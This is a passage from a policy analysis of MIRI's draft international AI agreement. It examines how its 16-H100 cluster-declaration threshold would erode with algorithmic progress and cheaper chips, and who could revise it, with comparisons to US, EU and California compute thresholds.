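
How well the proposed safeguards would protect owners depends heavily on the country. In the United States, an owner could go to court and journalists could investigate how officials used the register, but an owner in China would have much less protection against the state. International control wouldn't help much, because China would hold a veto on the council and the agreement relies on each government to police its own territory.

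Drafters could reduce the danger by limiting what officials may do with the information. The law could forbid them from using the register for tax, immigration or ordinary criminal investigations, and require them to delete entries after an owner gave up its chips. Independent courts could hear complaints. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal and procedural safeguards for all controls on computing, and monitoring methods that protect privacy. They would also reserve preventive controls for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

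The threshold protects some private computing. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3, which needs 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so an individual or small organisation with that hardware could use a powerful model without declaring anything. Eight H100s have only 640 GB, so if the parties lowered the threshold to eight and reduced the memory limit to match, an undeclared cluster could no longer hold the whole model in its chips' memory at that precision.

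## How the threshold ages and who may change it

A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents fixes an amount of computing speed. As algorithms improve, owners can do more with that speed, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the same speed also gets cheaper to buy, so more ordinary owners exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues reason that if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the cluster threshold must fall threefold each year too. For example, if a model takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the agreement begins, 16 H100s would need two years to train it. A year later, an equally capable model would take about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the same chips could train it in eight months. To restore the two-year margin, the parties would have to cut the threshold to about five H100s after one year, less than two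 after two years, and less than one after three.

Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale, and found faster improvement than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly fall at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but says that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

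The table shows how low the threshold would have to go at each rate. The last column gives the time until a single RTX 5090 gaming card, which counts as 0.42 of an H100, would exceed the threshold.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Threshold after 1 year (H100s) | After 2 years | After 3 years | One gaming card exceeds it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 years |
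| 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 1 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 16 months |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 0.004 | Less than 0.001 | 11 months |

MIRI's training limit leaves room for one to two years of progress before the agreement takes effect, which is at most a ninefold gain at the threefold yearly rate. At the sixfold yearly rate, two years would bring a 36-fold gain. The draft was already a year old in November 2026.

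### What the estimates measure

The threefold estimate covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The estimate of 16- to 60-fold covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It measures catch-up progress, meaning how much less computation later developers need to match a capability that already exists. The MIRI researcher drew a line through the models that were most efficient for their time.

Catching up is easier than leading, because a later developer can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. The estimate may also be too high. Developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and some test questions may have leaked into their training data. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

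The catch-up rate matters most to an agreement meant to stop people from reproducing the leading models of 2025. It matters less for preventing superintelligence, which nobody can copy because it hasn't been built, so a slower rate may suit MIRI's threshold better.

Several estimates are close to the threefold rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed halves every eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about threefold. But the last is based on the falling prices of open models, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as a study of pretraining.

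Even the threefold rate might not continue under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs, and developers were increasing their training computation about fourfold each year. Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms therefore came from larger runs, and a cap on training would stop that part.

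Epoch AI also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data. If so, a ban on research into algorithms would have to cover the collection, filtering and generation of data as well. MIRI expects its agreement to limit improvements in data quality only to some extent.

### Faster and cheaper chips

Because the draft measures speed and memory, an owner with faster chips can keep fewer of them undeclared, and no more computing power in total. The limit is 16 H100s, nine H200s, seven B200s or four B300s. Memory sets the limit for the H200s and B300s. If the drafters had written "16 chips", an owner could have kept 16 B300s undeclared, which are as fast as about 37 H100s at 16 bits.

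The price of a cluster at the threshold, about $500,000 in 2025, also falls. If the computing speed a dollar buys kept growing by 30% a year, as in Barnett's study of AI research, the same cluster speed would cost about $135,000 after five years and $36,000 after ten. A threshold chosen partly because few individuals could afford to exceed it would then cover many small businesses and some enthusiasts.

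Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre with more efficient chips is also easier to conceal, because it needs less electricity for the same performance. This is one reason their draft bans research into faster or more efficient AI chips. They add that the ban might have to extend to consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently.

The coalition's council could also limit how many AI chips manufacturers make each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth, which might keep prices up. But the ban on research doesn't clearly stop a manufacturer from producing a faster chip that it designed before the agreement began.

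### How much depends on the research ban

MIRI relies on its research ban to keep the threshold from falling to the level of home computers. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so the ban would have to slow progress enormously.

The table shows how long the threshold would last under bans of different strength. For example, if the ban slows progress to a tenth of its former pace, ten years bring as much improvement as one year did before.

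| Pace of progress under the ban | Threshold must fall to 8 (3-fold rate) | Threshold must fall to 1 (3-fold rate) | Threshold must fall to 1 (16-fold rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Half | 15 months | 5 years | 2 years |
| A tenth | 6 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| A hundredth | 63 years | 250 years | 100 years |

At the threefold rate, a ban that stopped half of all progress would add only two and a half years to the life of the threshold, though stopping that much would be impressive for a law on research. To keep the threshold above one H100 for 25 years, the ban would have to stop 90% of progress, which would be hard because about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed little hardware.

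People can also improve a model's performance without changing its parameters, for instance by writing better prompts. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes such techniques, but its commentary says that the ban would need to cover algorithms used to run models as well as those used to train them. The drafters would have to resolve this inconsistency, because the gains can be large. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, improvements made after the main training, including fine-tuning and prompting, can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. At the threefold rate, that equals about one and a half to three years of progress.

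The parties would also need to know how fast the threshold was becoming outdated. Under the draft, the coalition's technical body may test models from declared training runs to decide whether to revise the thresholds. But those runs may use only approved methods, so anyone with a secret method would have a strong incentive not to use it in them. The tests would be better at showing what old methods can do than at revealing new ones. Evidence of secret progress would more likely come from informers or intelligence agencies.

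### Who may change the number

If waiting would pose a security risk, the draft lets the technical body's director-general immediately change the size of cluster that owners must declare, the training limits or the boundaries of banned research. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council, on which the United States and China each have a veto, approves it. The council appoints the director-general for four years and can recall them.

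Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. The same rule makes the limits hard to tighten. Suppose the director-general lowers the threshold from 16 to eight after a discovery reduces the compute needed for training. If China approves and the United States doesn't, the threshold returns to 16 after 30 days, even though 16 chips have become more dangerous.

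Thirty days is also too short for owners to move their chips. The draft gives owners 120 days from the start of the agreement to move clusters, but it sets no deadline for clusters that a later change brings under the rule. After the required 14 days' notice, an owner would have about two weeks to move the chips before the change might lapse. An emergency cut to the threshold could still make owners report their chips, or switch them off, while the council decided.

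Under the draft, emergency changes last 30 days, but each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. It is unclear whether a veto could end an emergency change sooner. If a veto took effect immediately, the director-general could act alone only until the United States or China objected.

Scher and colleagues think a cut to eight H100-equivalents might become necessary, but it would offset less than eight months of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate. It would also cover about 50% to 100% more clusters, on the assumptions used earlier to estimate their number. Frequent small cuts would therefore bring in many new owners without keeping up with algorithmic progress for long.

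For larger revisions, the council can amend the main text by consensus. Other countries can recommend amendments but can't vote on them. Every three years, the council must hold a review conference open to all parties. Scher and colleagues say this interval might need to be shorter. At the threefold yearly rate, algorithms would improve 27-fold between conferences.

### What happened to the American and European thresholds

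Executive Order 14110 let the US Secretary of Commerce update its thresholds regularly, but the order was revoked before anyone had tested how well this worked. Its training threshold of 10^26 FLOP was initially higher than the compute used to train any known model. By late 2025 the largest training runs used about five times the threshold, according to the Epoch AI estimate used in the argument for 64 chips.

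The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered only a few models at first, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but about 30 by 2025. The European Commission can raise or lower the figure, and the AI Act requires it to take account of better algorithms. The Commission can also apply the same duties to an individual model below the threshold if it is capable enough, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains.

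A change by the Commission takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. MIRI's draft instead requires the council's approval for lasting changes, and an emergency revision lapses without it. The European procedure therefore makes it easier to keep a threshold up to date. But it depends on governments trusting the Commission with that power, and the United States and China would probably not trust a new technical body as much.

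### Whether compute thresholds can last

Some critics think that thresholds based on computation will soon stop being useful, however often regulators revise them. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in late 2024, argues that as computation gets cheaper, regulators have to raise the threshold to spare small companies. But small models also become more capable, so a higher threshold misses more of the models that matter. According to the essay, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which it says had 1.8 trillion, on key tests within 18 months.

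The essay also argues that California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest models, was going out of date before it could become law, because it would probably not have covered OpenAI's o1-preview or o1-mini. These models perform better when they have more time to reason about a question. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

These criticisms concern rules for training models in a competitive industry. MIRI's agreement would try to slow the progress that makes such rules obsolete, so the GPT-4 example shows what would happen if the research ban failed. The point about reasoning applies more directly, because the owner of 16 undeclared H100s can run an existing model for longer on each problem without training anything.

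Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts disagreed more about whether to define some thresholds by training computation than about any of the survey's other 97 statements. In a separate public consultation, 14 of 45 participants said that such thresholds can quickly become outdated, and 26 said that regulators should combine them with other kinds. Schuett and colleagues asked about thresholds for models, not clusters, but a cluster threshold derived from a training limit can also quickly become outdated.

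SB 1047's cost test was meant to solve half of the dilemma. The bill would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. As computation became cheaper, developers could have used more of it before the bill applied to them. A similar test for clusters would make MIRI's problem worse. If prices kept falling at the rate Barnett found, a threshold fixed at $500,000 worth of chips would rise from 16 H100s to about 21 after one year and 59 after five. Better algorithms would also make each chip more useful.

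Another proposal is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The threshold would then fall automatically as algorithms improve. But researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate the adjustment, and rates from threefold to 60-fold would produce very different thresholds within a year.

The parties could avoid that calculation by agreeing on a fixed schedule. For example, the threshold could halve each year unless the United States and China both voted to keep it. Neither country could then preserve an outdated threshold by vetoing a change. But the threshold would fall from 16 H100s to one in four years, so the two governments would have to either agree that the research ban was working or start monitoring individual chips.
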